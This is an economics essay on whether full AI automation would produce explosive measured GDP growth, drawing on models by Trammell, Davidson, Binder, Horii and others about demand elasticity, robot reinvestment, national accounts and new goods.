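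In data on a broader group of US businesses from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, the average price paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Businesses would have had to buy 69% more tokens to keep their spending constant. Part of the drop came from customers moving to simpler models, so the price of a given quality fell by less.

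The top 1% of firms by AI use cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, though *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from Ramp, points out that many engineers take that month off. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that several other public indexes also showed prices falling sharply in October. Yet total AI spending among Ramp's customers rose 1.65% from September to a new peak that month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). So businesses were buying far more tokens than in the spring. If spending grew by 1.65% every month, it would rise 22% in a year, fast enough to increase its share of the economy but well short of what many investors had assumed.

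Buyers have also taken much of the benefit of falling prices as higher quality. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, while the average price developers paid per token stayed roughly flat because they kept moving to better models. This fits a finding by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, summarised by the blog Conversable Economist, that prices for a given capability fall almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises, so AI revenue grows only moderately.

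These figures put the elasticity somewhere near one, but they don't show whether it is above or below one. They also cover only businesses, which use tokens mostly as intermediate inputs. A hospital's demand for tokens is little guide to how much more treatment patients would buy if treatment became cheaper.

Today's elasticity therefore doesn't justify extrapolating over a thousandfold rise in AI output. Spending boomed while the price of GPT-4-level AI fell a thousandfold, but AI started from almost nothing, and this is how a good behaves on the rising side of Trammell's hump. Cloth stayed on that side for generations, so satiation may be a long way off, though we can't predict its date from current data.

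Demand could also change for reasons unrelated to price. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that business use of AI is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people still direct most of it. They can use only as much AI as they have time to instruct and check. If AI agents could work without supervision, that limit would disappear, and an elasticity measured in 2026 would be a poor guide to later demand.

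### How much more people could buy

Davidson gave a different argument for very large gains: most people could consume far more without wanting anything that Americans don't already buy. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of average income in the United States. If AI let everyone catch up, world output would rise about sixfold, which would take just under seven years at 30% annual growth.

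Benjamin Jones objected that this differs from the growth in models of AI, which concern the most advanced economies. Most countries are far behind because of weak property rights, corruption or conflict, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those. Davidson replied that a shortage of skills also holds poor countries back. Skilled people who move to poor countries often earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones, so plentiful AI expertise might raise incomes in poor countries even under the same governments.

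The other reviewer accepted that billions of people without modern appliances could keep demand strong for a long time. But he noted that growth of 30% a year would soon make everyone rich enough for satiation to matter.

Davidson also made his argument about the consumption of the rich to this reviewer, this time estimating that world output could rise 60-fold to 6,000-fold. The reviewer answered that Jeff Bezos has roughly 60,000 times the reviewer's wealth but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos invests most of his income and probably spends the rest on things deliberately made with a lot of labour, such as a tailored suit of wool that Peruvian villagers have spun by hand.

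The reviewer imagined an economy of 99 ordinary people and Jeff Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, each of which takes two units of inputs. If everyone consumed as Bezos does, output per unit of input would fall slightly, from 0.502 to 0.5. The reviewer concluded that consuming like the rich would not raise productivity.

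For GDP, however, the same example supports Davidson. Total output rises about 99-fold, from 10,099 units to a million, and statisticians would record that as growth. This would take about a hundred times the inputs, which is impossible if the inputs are human hours but might be possible if they are robots. Whether the growth could happen therefore depends on what people value in the suit. Robots can supply everyone with the fit and the feel of the cloth, but if people want cloth that villagers spun by hand, the supply depends on the number of villagers.

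By the end, the two disagreed less. The reviewer was sure that the gains would eventually run out, but he conceded that this might not happen until productivity reached 100 or 1,000 times today's level, which he expected to take decades or centuries. He also agreed that health might differ from household goods. A family has no use for a tenth household robot, but people will probably always pay for better health, and might pay more for it as the rest of their lives improved.

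Davidson's last case was military competition. If robots made weapons much cheaper, governments that want an advantage might spend more on defence, because an army's strength depends on what its rivals have. The complements model would instead predict that they spend less on defence and more on other things. The reviewer agreed that demand would favour explosive growth if governments did spend more. Trammell told Epoch AI that countries might keep racing for military reasons even if each would prefer to slow down and be safer.

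Rivalry prevents satiation, but it doesn't by itself raise spending. In a simple contest model, two countries compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. Each then spends a quarter of the prize's value, whatever a weapon costs. If the price halves, both buy twice as many and neither gains an advantage. Military spending stays constant, as it does when σ = 1. It rises only if cheaper weapons make victory more valuable or make a lead in numbers more decisive.

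Even if military spending stayed a constant share of GDP, military output would not disappear from the growth figures as corn did. If governments spent 3% of GDP on robot weapons and the output of those weapons doubled every year, this would add about two percentage points to annual GDP growth for as long as the arms race continued.

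## Reinvestment in robots and computing power

Robots can make more robots as well as things for households and governments, and every new robot that a firm keeps counts in GDP as investment. Real GDP could therefore grow explosively while people's consumption barely rose, provided that owners kept spending heavily on new machines as the machines became cheap.

### Growth from reinvestment alone

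Suppose an economy has K robots and each makes A robots' worth of output a year, so total output is AK. The owners use a share s of this output to build new robots, which adds sAK robots in a year, while a fraction d of the old ones wears out. The stock changes by (sA − d)K, so

growth rate of the robot stock = sA − d

If each robot's yearly output is worth two robots, a tenth of the robots wear out each year, and the owners reinvest 20% of output, the stock of robots grows by 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 30% a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 90%, and if they reinvest only 5%, it doesn't grow. In Trammell's model, real GDP grows at the same rate because robots can produce everything. That rate is sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, A is each robot's yearly output measured in robots, and d is the share of robots that wear out each year.

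Better technology raises A, so growth speeds up until robots reproduce as fast as physics allows. Trammell takes octopuses, which double about every 20 days, as a lower bound on that pace. He expects that machines could reproduce faster, since there is no reason to think that evolution found the fastest way. Robots could also divide the work along a specialised supply chain, whereas an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself. If people automate everything, his central case is that growth peaks six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate. The middle half of his probability distribution runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate, which is too wide to be much of a forecast.

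The formula also assumes that doubling the robots exactly doubles output. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this is a knife-edge assumption, because growth must eventually fade if returns diminish even slightly. Shortages of land or energy could cause diminishing returns. But growth can fade slowly. Suppose output is proportional to K to the power 0.9 instead of K, and the robot stock initially grows by 30% a year with d at 10%. Growth slows to 22% after the stock has risen tenfold and to 10% after a thousandfold rise, and it stops at about a millionfold. With a power of 0.7, growth falls to 10% after a tenfold rise and stops at about a hundredfold.

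Erdil and Besiroglu point out that owners can also invest in research, which raises A as the stock of machines grows. They use an estimate of how quickly new ideas have become harder to find in the US economy to calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as the power was above 0.68.

### How quickly machines could copy themselves

Erdil and Besiroglu also work out how cheap AI workers must be for reinvestment alone to produce explosive growth. An AI worker here is enough computing hardware to do one person's job. In their model, the economy combines workers with ordinary capital such as buildings, technology stays constant, and output grows by 30% a year or more if

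cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 10%, an AI worker can cost at most about $5,600. The limit is $15,000 at 20% and $40,000 at 40%. Their own 2023 estimate of the cost was $15,000, which they reached by dividing a rough figure for the computation a human brain performs by the amount of computation a dollar of hardware then bought. That put the required saving rate at about 20%, which is normal for Western countries and well below past rates in Japan or China. They add that AI could raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot, or lower it because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now.

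The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If human work takes ten times as much computation as assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The result also depends on the assumption that machines wear out at far less than 30% a year. If hardware and buildings both lost 20% of their value annually, the required saving rate would rise from 20% to 33%.

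The researcher Carl Shulman expects much faster growth. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he asks how long a fully automated industry would take to copy all its parts. For comparison, he notes that cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, duckweed can double in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks.

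- A leading AI chip cost about $30,000 at the time of the interview, and by his estimate it performed about as much computation as a human brain. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours.
- An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and, with good enough software, could replace several factory workers. He thinks better technology would bring the payback time well below a year.
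- The best solar panels, in sunny places, return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. He expects that further progress could bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month.

Shulman concedes that these payback times are underestimates for an industry that is expanding quickly. The chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Chipmakers normally recover the cost of a factory over many years of production, but a firm doubling its capacity within a year has to pay for the new factories almost at once. He thinks AI labour would be valuable enough to cover the resulting higher chip prices.

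His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated organisms reproduce slowly. Human populations grow by about 4% a year at best, so an economy that has to copy chip factories might take years to double. Shulman accepted the pattern but attributed much of it to limited food and the time needed to learn. Chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks, which no wild bird could do. People need years of education, while a trained AI can be copied onto another computer.

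Another weakness of payback times is that they value a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by tracking physical inputs. He uses US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast they could expand together with 2017 production methods if robots and computers did all the work. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but by his estimate the economy takes about a year to double because robots and chips are only a small part of what it has to reproduce. The rest is mostly machinery, metals, power supplies and buildings.

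His more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), shows how much growth slows with consumption. If owners reinvest everything, output doubles in 1.2 years when factories run at the rate they could sustain in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. With a plausible amount of consumption, the doubling times lengthen to 2.2 and 1.2 years, or annual growth of 38% and 77%. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where producers can also switch to cheaper or faster methods, the economy doubles every four to eight months with full reinvestment.

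These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The US economy doesn't, and Binder expects its total production to take several years to double the first time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition as a small automated sector that reinvests all its net output, with extra investment from the rest of the economy. During the transition, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would temporarily raise the prices of physical goods and therefore the weight of machines in GDP.

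Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because he thinks prices would change so much that the figure could be misleading. His doubling times show how fast machines might multiply, but measured GDP growth also depends on what people would pay for them.

### How robots that build robots enter GDP

GDP counts a robot that only builds other robots as a final good, just as it counts one that cooks dinner for a family. An automated industry that used all its output to expand would therefore add the market value of its new machines to GDP every year, even if it sold nothing to households.

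The reviewer who discussed Jeff Bezos's spending with Davidson wrote that Bezos puts most of his income into investments, and that these are not part of GDP. That is true when he buys existing shares from another investor, because the two only swap assets and nothing is produced. Rising share prices do not add to GDP either. But if a company issues $1 billion of new shares to him and spends the money on newly built robots, GDP includes the robots. It also includes new robots that a company buys with its profits instead of paying dividends.

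Consider an economy in which consumption never changes, firms buy twice as many robots each year as the year before, and robots are the only form of investment. If robots always take 20% of spending, real growth under the Fisher index is

√[(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) × 1/(0.8/1 + 0.2/2)] = √(1.200 × 1.111) = 1.155

or about 15% a year. The first factor measures growth at the first year's prices and the second at the next year's prices. With a constant investment share of 40%, growth is 32%. The share has to be about 37% to reach the 30% threshold. After ten years, real GDP is four times its starting level in the 20% case and 16 times in the 40% case, although nobody consumes anything more.

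The investment share avoids falling only if the price of robots drops by no more than half each year relative to consumption goods. If the price fell by 60% a year, spending on robots would shrink by a fifth each year. An investment share that started at 40% would drop to 18% in five years, and GDP growth would fall to about 13%, even though the number of robots bought would still be doubling.

### What supports the price of machines

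Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose one robot can turn itself into a hundred by next year. The return is enormous when measured in robots. But if people mainly want to watch ballerinas, and the number of ballerinas is fixed, the price of a robot in ballet tickets could fall by 99% that year. An investor who gave up one ticket to buy a robot would then have a hundred robots that are together worth one ticket.

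The flat-consumption economy has the same problem. When the number of robots doubles and their price halves, the owner of a growing fleet can afford no more consumption than before. Someone who saves only to consume later would stop buying robots. If everyone saved only for that reason, robots would be worthless and their share of spending would be zero, however fast they multiplied.

Investment can hold its share if machines help to make consumption goods, even slightly. Durán and Licandro show this with a model of an economy that has two sectors. Durán and Licandro (2022), in *Is the output growth rate in NIPA a welfare measure?*, assume that machines make new machines in proportion to their number, while consumption rises only with the number of machines to the power α, which is below one. Machines keep getting cheaper relative to consumption goods, yet their share of spending stays constant.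 In a simple version, households value every 1% rise in consumption equally and discount the future at a rate ρ. If machines grow at a rate γ, then

spending on new machines ÷ spending on consumption = αγ/ρ

Suppose machines double every year, ρ is 5% and nothing wears out.

| α | Rise in consumption when machines double | Investment share | Real GDP growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 26% | 82% | 84% |
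| 0.10 | 7% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 12% | 9% |

In the third row, people's consumption grows at an ordinary 3.5% a year while measured GDP grows explosively. Households spend 41% of their income on machines because, when machines double every year and people are patient, even a weak effect of machines on consumption makes the investment worthwhile. If households discounted the future at 20% instead, perhaps because they feared war or expropriation, they would invest only 15% of their income and GDP growth would fall to 14%.

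If α is constant, machines never lose their ability to raise consumption. This in effect assumes that σ is one between machines and whatever else consumption requires, such as human performers. If σ is 0.5, α falls as machines accumulate. Starting from one-third, it drops to about 1.5% after the stock of machines has doubled five times and to 0.05% after ten doublings. Owners who care only about consumption would then have little reason to spend much on more machines, so investment would keep its share only if they had some other motive.

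### Reasons to keep building

In his exchange with the reviewer who had brought up Bezos, Davidson described robots that could mine raw materials and build factories without human help. He assumed that they would be useless for some jobs, such as giving massages or serving as priests, and that too many robot butlers would get in the way. People might then build only enough robots for their immediate needs, or they might build vast numbers to do research, above all on human health.

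The reviewer, who had already distinguished health from household goods, agreed that medical research could keep the number of robots growing. He was less convinced about robots in general. He accepted that output might one day be proportional to capital, as in the sA − d model, but thought that people who became more productive might choose to own less capital. Davidson asked whether people might choose slower growth even if the economy could grow by 30% a year without human work. The reviewer said yes, because demand would run out at some point.

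They largely agreed that research was a better reason than housework to keep building robots. But demand for health supports spending on robots only as long as additional robots keep producing discoveries. Trammell notes that some technological progress may have to happen in sequence. If researchers have to follow patients for ten years to see whether a drug extends life, a thousand times more robots won't give them the answer sooner.

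Competition between countries gives a stronger reason to reinvest quickly. Suppose two countries start with equally large automated industries that could each double in about ten months. If one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice as much production after two years. Binder considers it conservative to assume that owners reinvest only half, since countries and companies would fear falling behind. This differs from the contest over weapons in the previous section, where cheaper weapons left military spending unchanged. Here, a country that spends more on machines now can produce more of everything later, including weapons.

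A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that arms races and projects to remake the world for an ideology or religion have no upper limit. The first reader accepted that a government could cover the solar system with statues of its leader, but he didn't see this as a normal extension of today's economy. He is right that fast growth of this kind requires particular people to want particular things, and that cheap robots alone would not create the demand.

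Space could provide some of the demand for more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the likely results of advanced AI. People who want to explore or settle other solar systems could use far more machines than anyone needs at home. It's less clear what GDP would record. When Patel asked how a self-copying space probe would appear in GDP, Imas answered that it would depend on how the accounts were set up. Trammell considered a case where the accounts treat the probe as a person that owns itself and decides whether to spend on a new probe or on a ballet.

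Some people may also want wealth for its own sake. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend but prefers that it build more data centres. Trammell argued that such people would come to own most of the wealth, because those who never feel they have enough machines save more than everyone else. At the growth rate in the two-country example, people who start with 10% of the machines and reinvest everything could take less than six years to overtake owners who reinvest half.

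Imas doubted that many people are like this. Rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and they eventually bought things or built libraries. If people had all the machines they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would consume more. Trammell replied that people with unlimited appetites for wealth already exist. They haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Longer lives or better-designed trusts might change that. He added that even people who don't love wealth might accumulate it to influence politics or religion. Others might do so to create large numbers of happy beings, because they believe more happy lives make the world better.

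People who own most of the machines may still account for only a small share of GDP. Suppose a few owners reinvest everything their robots make and never trade with anyone else. Statisticians have to value the new robots at the market price of similar ones. If other people already have all the robots they want, that price will be close to zero, and the fleet will add little to GDP even if it doubles every month. The price stays well above zero only if somebody will give up valuable consumption for one more robot. An owner who sells ballet tickets or beachfront land to buy more robots therefore raises measured growth more than one who just lets a fleet multiply. An arms race has a similar effect if governments tax their citizens to pay for it.

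### Net output and welfare

Gross domestic product includes machines that only replace worn-out ones. Net domestic product subtracts depreciation, the loss in value of existing capital through wear and obsolescence. The gap between the two could become large if robots wear out quickly. Suppose a firm starts the year with 100 robots, loses half of them to wear and finishes with 200. It has to build 150 robots to gain 100, so a third of its investment is replacement.

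If the whole economy does this every year, with flat consumption and a gross investment share of 40%, net investment is about 27% of GDP and 31% of net product. Real GDP grows by 32% a year and real net product by 24%, so only GDP growth passes the 30% threshold. Durán and Licandro note that when investment grows faster than consumption, net product grows more slowly than GDP because investment has a smaller weight in net product.

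Durán and Licandro argue that output net of depreciation is what matters for people's welfare, since a worn-out machine won't produce anything in future. They also argue that investment should count, because a household that buys a machine gives up consumption now for consumption later. It keeps buying until a dollar spent on machines is worth as much to it as a dollar spent on consumption. Its current spending on consumption and net investment therefore shows how much it values both the present and the future. From this, they prove that chained growth of net output measures the gain in welfare, expressed as the rise in income at current prices that people would consider equally good.

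Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, investment grows by 6% and investment takes 20% of output. Chained output then grows by 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. If people instead received the same consumption from nature, without having to invest, output would grow by only 2%. They would be equally well off in both economies. Durán and Licandro explain that both rates measure welfare correctly, but in units of current income, which includes investment only in the economy that has to produce.

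In the much more extreme case of the flat-consumption economy, GDP can grow by 32% a year while people consume exactly what they would in an economy that didn't grow. Households who cared only about consumption would never choose this, so the welfare result can't justify the 32%. The growth is worth something to owners who value exploring space, but two governments that build robots only to match each other would both record rapid growth without becoming safer.

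A policy mistake can also raise growth. Durán and Licandro consider a government that subsidises machine-building in an economy that was already investing the right amount. The subsidy raises measured growth but makes people worse off on the day it starts, because they have to give up more consumption than the extra machines are worth to them. The national accounts don't record this initial loss.

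## New goods can sustain measured growth or hold it down

The economist who discussed Jeff Bezos's refrigerators with Davidson expected demand for existing products to run out as people got richer. But he acknowledged that if AI invented a completely new type of product, people would move some of their spending to it, which could keep growth high for at least a while. If new products kept arriving, growth might stay high indefinitely.

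Trammell has shown that new goods can also keep GDP growth slow, even after machines have taken over all production. Whether GDP grows quickly or slowly depends largely on how fast the output of each new good grows while people are spending a lot on it.

### A steady stream of inventions

Suppose someone invents one new product every decade. Each product accounts for 10% of spending in its first ten years, and its output doubles every year. After that, people have as much of it as they want, its output stays constant, and its price falls until it accounts for almost no spending. The output of everything else never changes.

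GDP then grows by 2^0.1 − 1 = 7.2% a year, doubling every decade. After a century it is about a thousand times its starting level, although people have gained only ten products. GDP rises exponentially while the number of products rises linearly, because each new product doubles a GDP that the earlier ones have already raised. People still buy the same amount of food and housing as their great-grandparents did, and couldn't buy a thousand times as much.

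One product at a time isn't enough for explosive growth. If it accounted for 10% of spending, its output would have to rise almost 14-fold every year to bring GDP growth to 30%. But if four products were always in their growth phase, with 40% of spending between them, GDP would grow by 32% a year. Sustaining this would take only four such inventions a decade.

The economist Ryo Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, proves a general version of this result. Measured growth can continue forever with a constant number of new goods a year if each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages and people spend little on very old goods. No good's quantity or quality has to grow exponentially. In his basic model, firms improve quickly at making a new product and then more slowly as it ages, and long-run GDP growth is

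g = β(ψ − σ)/(1 − σ)

Here β is the yearly productivity gain on a brand-new product, ψ measures how much past improvements help with later ones, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between goods. The formula holds when ψ is between σ and one. With Horii's illustrative values of 4% for β, 0.9 for ψ and 0.8 for σ, GDP grows by 2% a year. GDP growth can't exceed β because it is an average of the gains on new and old products. With the same ψ and σ, GDP growth of 30% a year would require yearly productivity gains of 60% on the newest products.

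In this model, inventing more products each year raises growth only temporarily. When Horii simulates a permanent 10% rise in research productivity, the number of new products each year ends up 10% higher, but GDP growth returns to its old rate as the stock of existing products also becomes 10% larger. In the earlier example, introducing four products at a time raised growth permanently because each took its 10% of spending from goods whose output never grew. Horii's new products compete for spending mostly with other recent products. AI that multiplied inventions would therefore raise growth only temporarily in his model, unless it also sped up the improvement of each product after its launch. Horii notes that more research might also speed up this improvement, but his basic model leaves that effect out.

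### Slow growth after full automation

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives a simple example of the opposite effect. Everyone has the same preferences over two goods, with utility

u = log(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of goods 1 and 2 that each person consumes. An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so it becomes less valuable as people get more of it. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1. The growth rates below compound continuously.

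1. At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2% a year, and so does GDP.
2. When each person has one unit of good 1, a breakthrough automates all production and also makes good 2 possible, at the same cost as good 1. A second unit of good 1 would now be worth less than a unit of good 2, so people put all their extra income into good 2. Productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year for 14 years, and GDP grows at the same rate. By the end, each person consumes one unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2.
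3. Productivity in good 2 then stops growing, while productivity in good 1 starts to grow by 100% a year. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, the value of one more unit halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP grows by 100%/67 = 1.5% a year.

GDP now grows more slowly than it did before automation, even though machines do all the work and the output of good 1 is growing very fast. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, but people would be much worse off.

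GDP rises 67-fold in the 14 years before the slowdown, so AI's effect would be obvious in the official figures. Later growth is so slow because the boom lasts so long. If the boom had lasted only five years, good 1 would have kept 22% of spending, and GDP would have grown by 22% a year afterwards. The example shows that full automation doesn't guarantee that explosive GDP growth will last.

### Goods that people can have enough of

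Good 1 keeps its 1/67 share because log(x₁) has no upper limit. Trammell suspects that the benefit from most real goods does have a limit. In that case, good 1's share would shrink towards zero, and GDP growth could fall to zero.

In his interview with Epoch AI, he illustrated such a limit with the Golden Horde, a Mongol state whose people rode horses, drank their milk and used their skins. Someone with ten horses was better off than someone with five, but no number of horses would have provided the living standard of a middle-class American today. Any index that doubles whenever all quantities double would still rise without limit as the herd grew. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) mentions the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth, because no cure was for sale.

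They write the utility from consuming a quantity c of one good as

u(c) = ū − (c + c̄)^(1−θ)/(θ − 1), with θ above one

As c grows, the last term approaches zero and utility approaches its ceiling, ū. The constant c̄ makes utility zero when consumption is zero. Total utility is the sum over all goods, so once people have plenty of everything, only new or better goods can make them much better off. These preferences aren't homothetic. For example, someone might prefer one full meal to a crumb of bread and one bar of music, but would prefer unlimited food and music to unlimited food alone.

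Suppose an economy produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and once people can hear a reasonable number of them, their quantity grows by 1% a year. Spending gradually moves to quartets, as in Baumol's cost disease, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. When people have plenty of both goods, σ is approximately 1/θ. With a θ of 2, the slowdown looks like this.

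| Years after food and quartets have equal shares | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Over that century, GDP rises about fivefold, whereas it would rise 148-fold in an economy that never invented quartets. Trammell points out that banning string quartets would therefore raise GDP growth, even though both economies have the same amount of food and the one with the lower GDP also has music.

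### Whether this is ordinary cost disease

Jess Riedel, who commented on Trammell's 2025 post, thought that the surprising result came from the utility function and had little to do with automation or new goods. To show this, he changed the two-good example so that both goods are available from the start. Productivity grows by, say, 5% a year in good 1 and 1% in good 2. People ignore good 2 until they have enough of good 1. Then they start to buy it, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1% through Baumol's cost disease, reaching 3% after about 70 years.

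In Riedel's version, automation can arrive at any time and speed up improvement in both goods. Long-run growth is 4% if both improve four times as fast, still below the original 5%, and 10% if they improve ten times as fast. He concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the effects of AI. Growth might slow when people have had enough of something, but he saw no special reason for that to happen just when automation arrives.

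Trammell was happy to call this a Baumol effect. He thought his example still mattered because people who expect bottlenecks usually point to goods that only humans can make, and others reply that few such goods exist. His example does not depend on goods of that kind. He also denied that the timing would be a coincidence. The technology that automates existing work would probably also make new products possible, and there is no reason to expect their output to grow as fast as that of the old ones. Even at 30% a year, the economy would soon be several orders of magnitude larger, and preferences could change at any point along the way.

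Riedel asked what product an economy could never make without full automation, however long it grew. The only example he could think of was a handmade painting of a fully automated economy. If a product is just too expensive today, ordinary growth would eventually make it affordable, and any slowdown it caused would happen with or without AI. Trammell changed his title to make clear that his example combined automation with new goods.

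This objection has some force. It implies that we could learn a lot about future growth by asking what people would want if they were much richer, even before we know what machines will invent. Riedel answered that some people will want to build planet-sized computers or explore other galaxies, and that GDP should grow quickly as long as they don't put nearly all their effort into goals that have a natural limit. The same people's demand for machines could keep reinvestment high.

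### When every good becomes free

Riedel also suspected that this kind of slowdown required dramatically different goods, like good 1 and good 2. Trammell answered with a model, *Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP*, in which all goods are equally desirable and go through the same history. The output of each good eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP growth never changes.

Trammell compares the model to the market for books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If they wanted only old stories, the output of everything they read would already have exploded.

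There is an endless line of goods, and utility from each is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the quantity consumed, so no good can provide more than one unit of utility. A good that will become free in i periods costs i today. With the budget that Trammell chooses, people start to buy a good exactly one period before it becomes free, and consume a quantity of −log(i). Its weight in total spending and the growth rate of its quantity are then

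weight = −4i × log(i)

growth rate = −1/(i × log(i))

When we multiply the two, i and log(i) cancel, and every good contributes exactly 4. The goods people are paying for are spread evenly over one period, so GDP growth is always 4, or 400% per period.

| Periods until the good is free | Quantity consumed | Weight in spending | Growth rate per period | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 4 |
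| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 289% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 14,476% | 4 |

As a good approaches the date when it becomes free, its output grows faster and faster, but people spend less and less on it, and newer goods take its place. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since people stopped turning higher output into larger families. Spending on cloth, steel and cars first rose and then fell, which fits this pattern.

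Growth of 400% would be explosive if a period lasted a year, but the model doesn't specify how long a period is. Yearly growth in the model is 4 divided by the number of years between a good's first sale and the day it becomes free. GDP grows by 2% a year if that takes 200 years, and by about 31% a year if it takes 13. The model shows that GDP growth needn't accelerate just because the output of every individual good does, but it doesn't imply that growth will be slow after automation.

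Another commenter on the 2025 post, Karthik Tadepalli, thought the outcome would depend on whether people or machines make the new goods. In his view, machines keep taking over the production of old goods, while new goods tend to need a lot of human labour and so improve slowly. If machines made most of AI's new products from the start, he expected the output of those products to grow quickly and the slowdown not to occur. Trammell replied that GDP growth could stay slow even if the output of every good, including new ones, kept accelerating. That is true in the model, but the same model would give GDP growth of 200% a year if machines could take a product from first sale to abundance in two years instead of 200, so it still matters a great deal who makes the new goods.

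### Why more goods could mean slower growth

If new goods improved as fast as old ones, adding them wouldn't slow GDP growth. Semiconductors, for example, are a fairly recent invention, and their output has grown much faster than that of live music. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still slow growth.

First, researchers have to divide their time among more goods. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year if they all worked on one good. If they split their time evenly over n goods and discoveries about one don't help with the others, productivity in each good grows by (5/n)% a year, and so does GDP in the long run. In some growth models, this is why growth hasn't sped up despite a huge rise in the number of researchers. Trammell notes that goods in these models are usually close substitutes, so people would be better off with fewer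 goods that improved faster. If each good can only be so useful, the extra variety can be worth the slower growth.

Second, firms often learn by producing. They make few units of a new good while it is expensive, so their production methods may improve more slowly than those for a good already past the prototype stage. This probably doesn't apply to every new product, and Horii assumes instead that firms improve fastest at the start.

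For the first reason, AI could slow measured growth even while producing far more inventions. If machines did a hundred times as much research but spread it over a thousand times as many goods, each good would improve at a tenth of its earlier rate, and an economy that had been growing by 2% a year would grow by 0.2%. This assumes that discoveries about one good are useless for the rest, but general advances in robotics or materials would help with many goods at once.

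### The order of inventions

The order in which goods grow makes no difference to real GDP if everyone has the same homothetic preferences and those preferences never change. Otherwise, two economies can start and end with the same quantities of every good and still record different growth, because a good's growth counts for more when people spend a larger share of their money on it.

Suppose, for example, that people in the food economy enjoy string quartets for a century and then lose them. They now have only food, and exactly as much as if nobody had invented quartets. But their GDP is lower than it would have been without them, because quartets held down growth while they were spreading and GDP fell when they disappeared.

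In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, down to the last atom. In one of them, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. He said that unless preferences meet the conditions above, for any growth figure, some history between the same two endpoints would produce it, even with perfect measurement.

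Changes in who is rich can have the same effect. Suppose one group buys only wine and another buys only books. The wine drinkers have 90% of income in the first year, and the readers have 90% in the second. If wine output doubles in the first year and book output doubles in the second, GDP grows by 87% each year. If books double first and wine second, it grows by only 7% a year. Both economies end up with twice as much wine and twice as many books, but only one has had explosive growth. In reality, incomes rarely shift this much. If each group's share of income moved between 60% and 40%, GDP would grow by 52% a year in the first case and 32% in the second.

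Changing tastes can even raise measured GDP when the economy ends up producing no more of anything. If a product's output doubles while it is fashionable and takes 10% of spending, then halves back to its original level when it takes only 1%, measured GDP ends up 6% higher.

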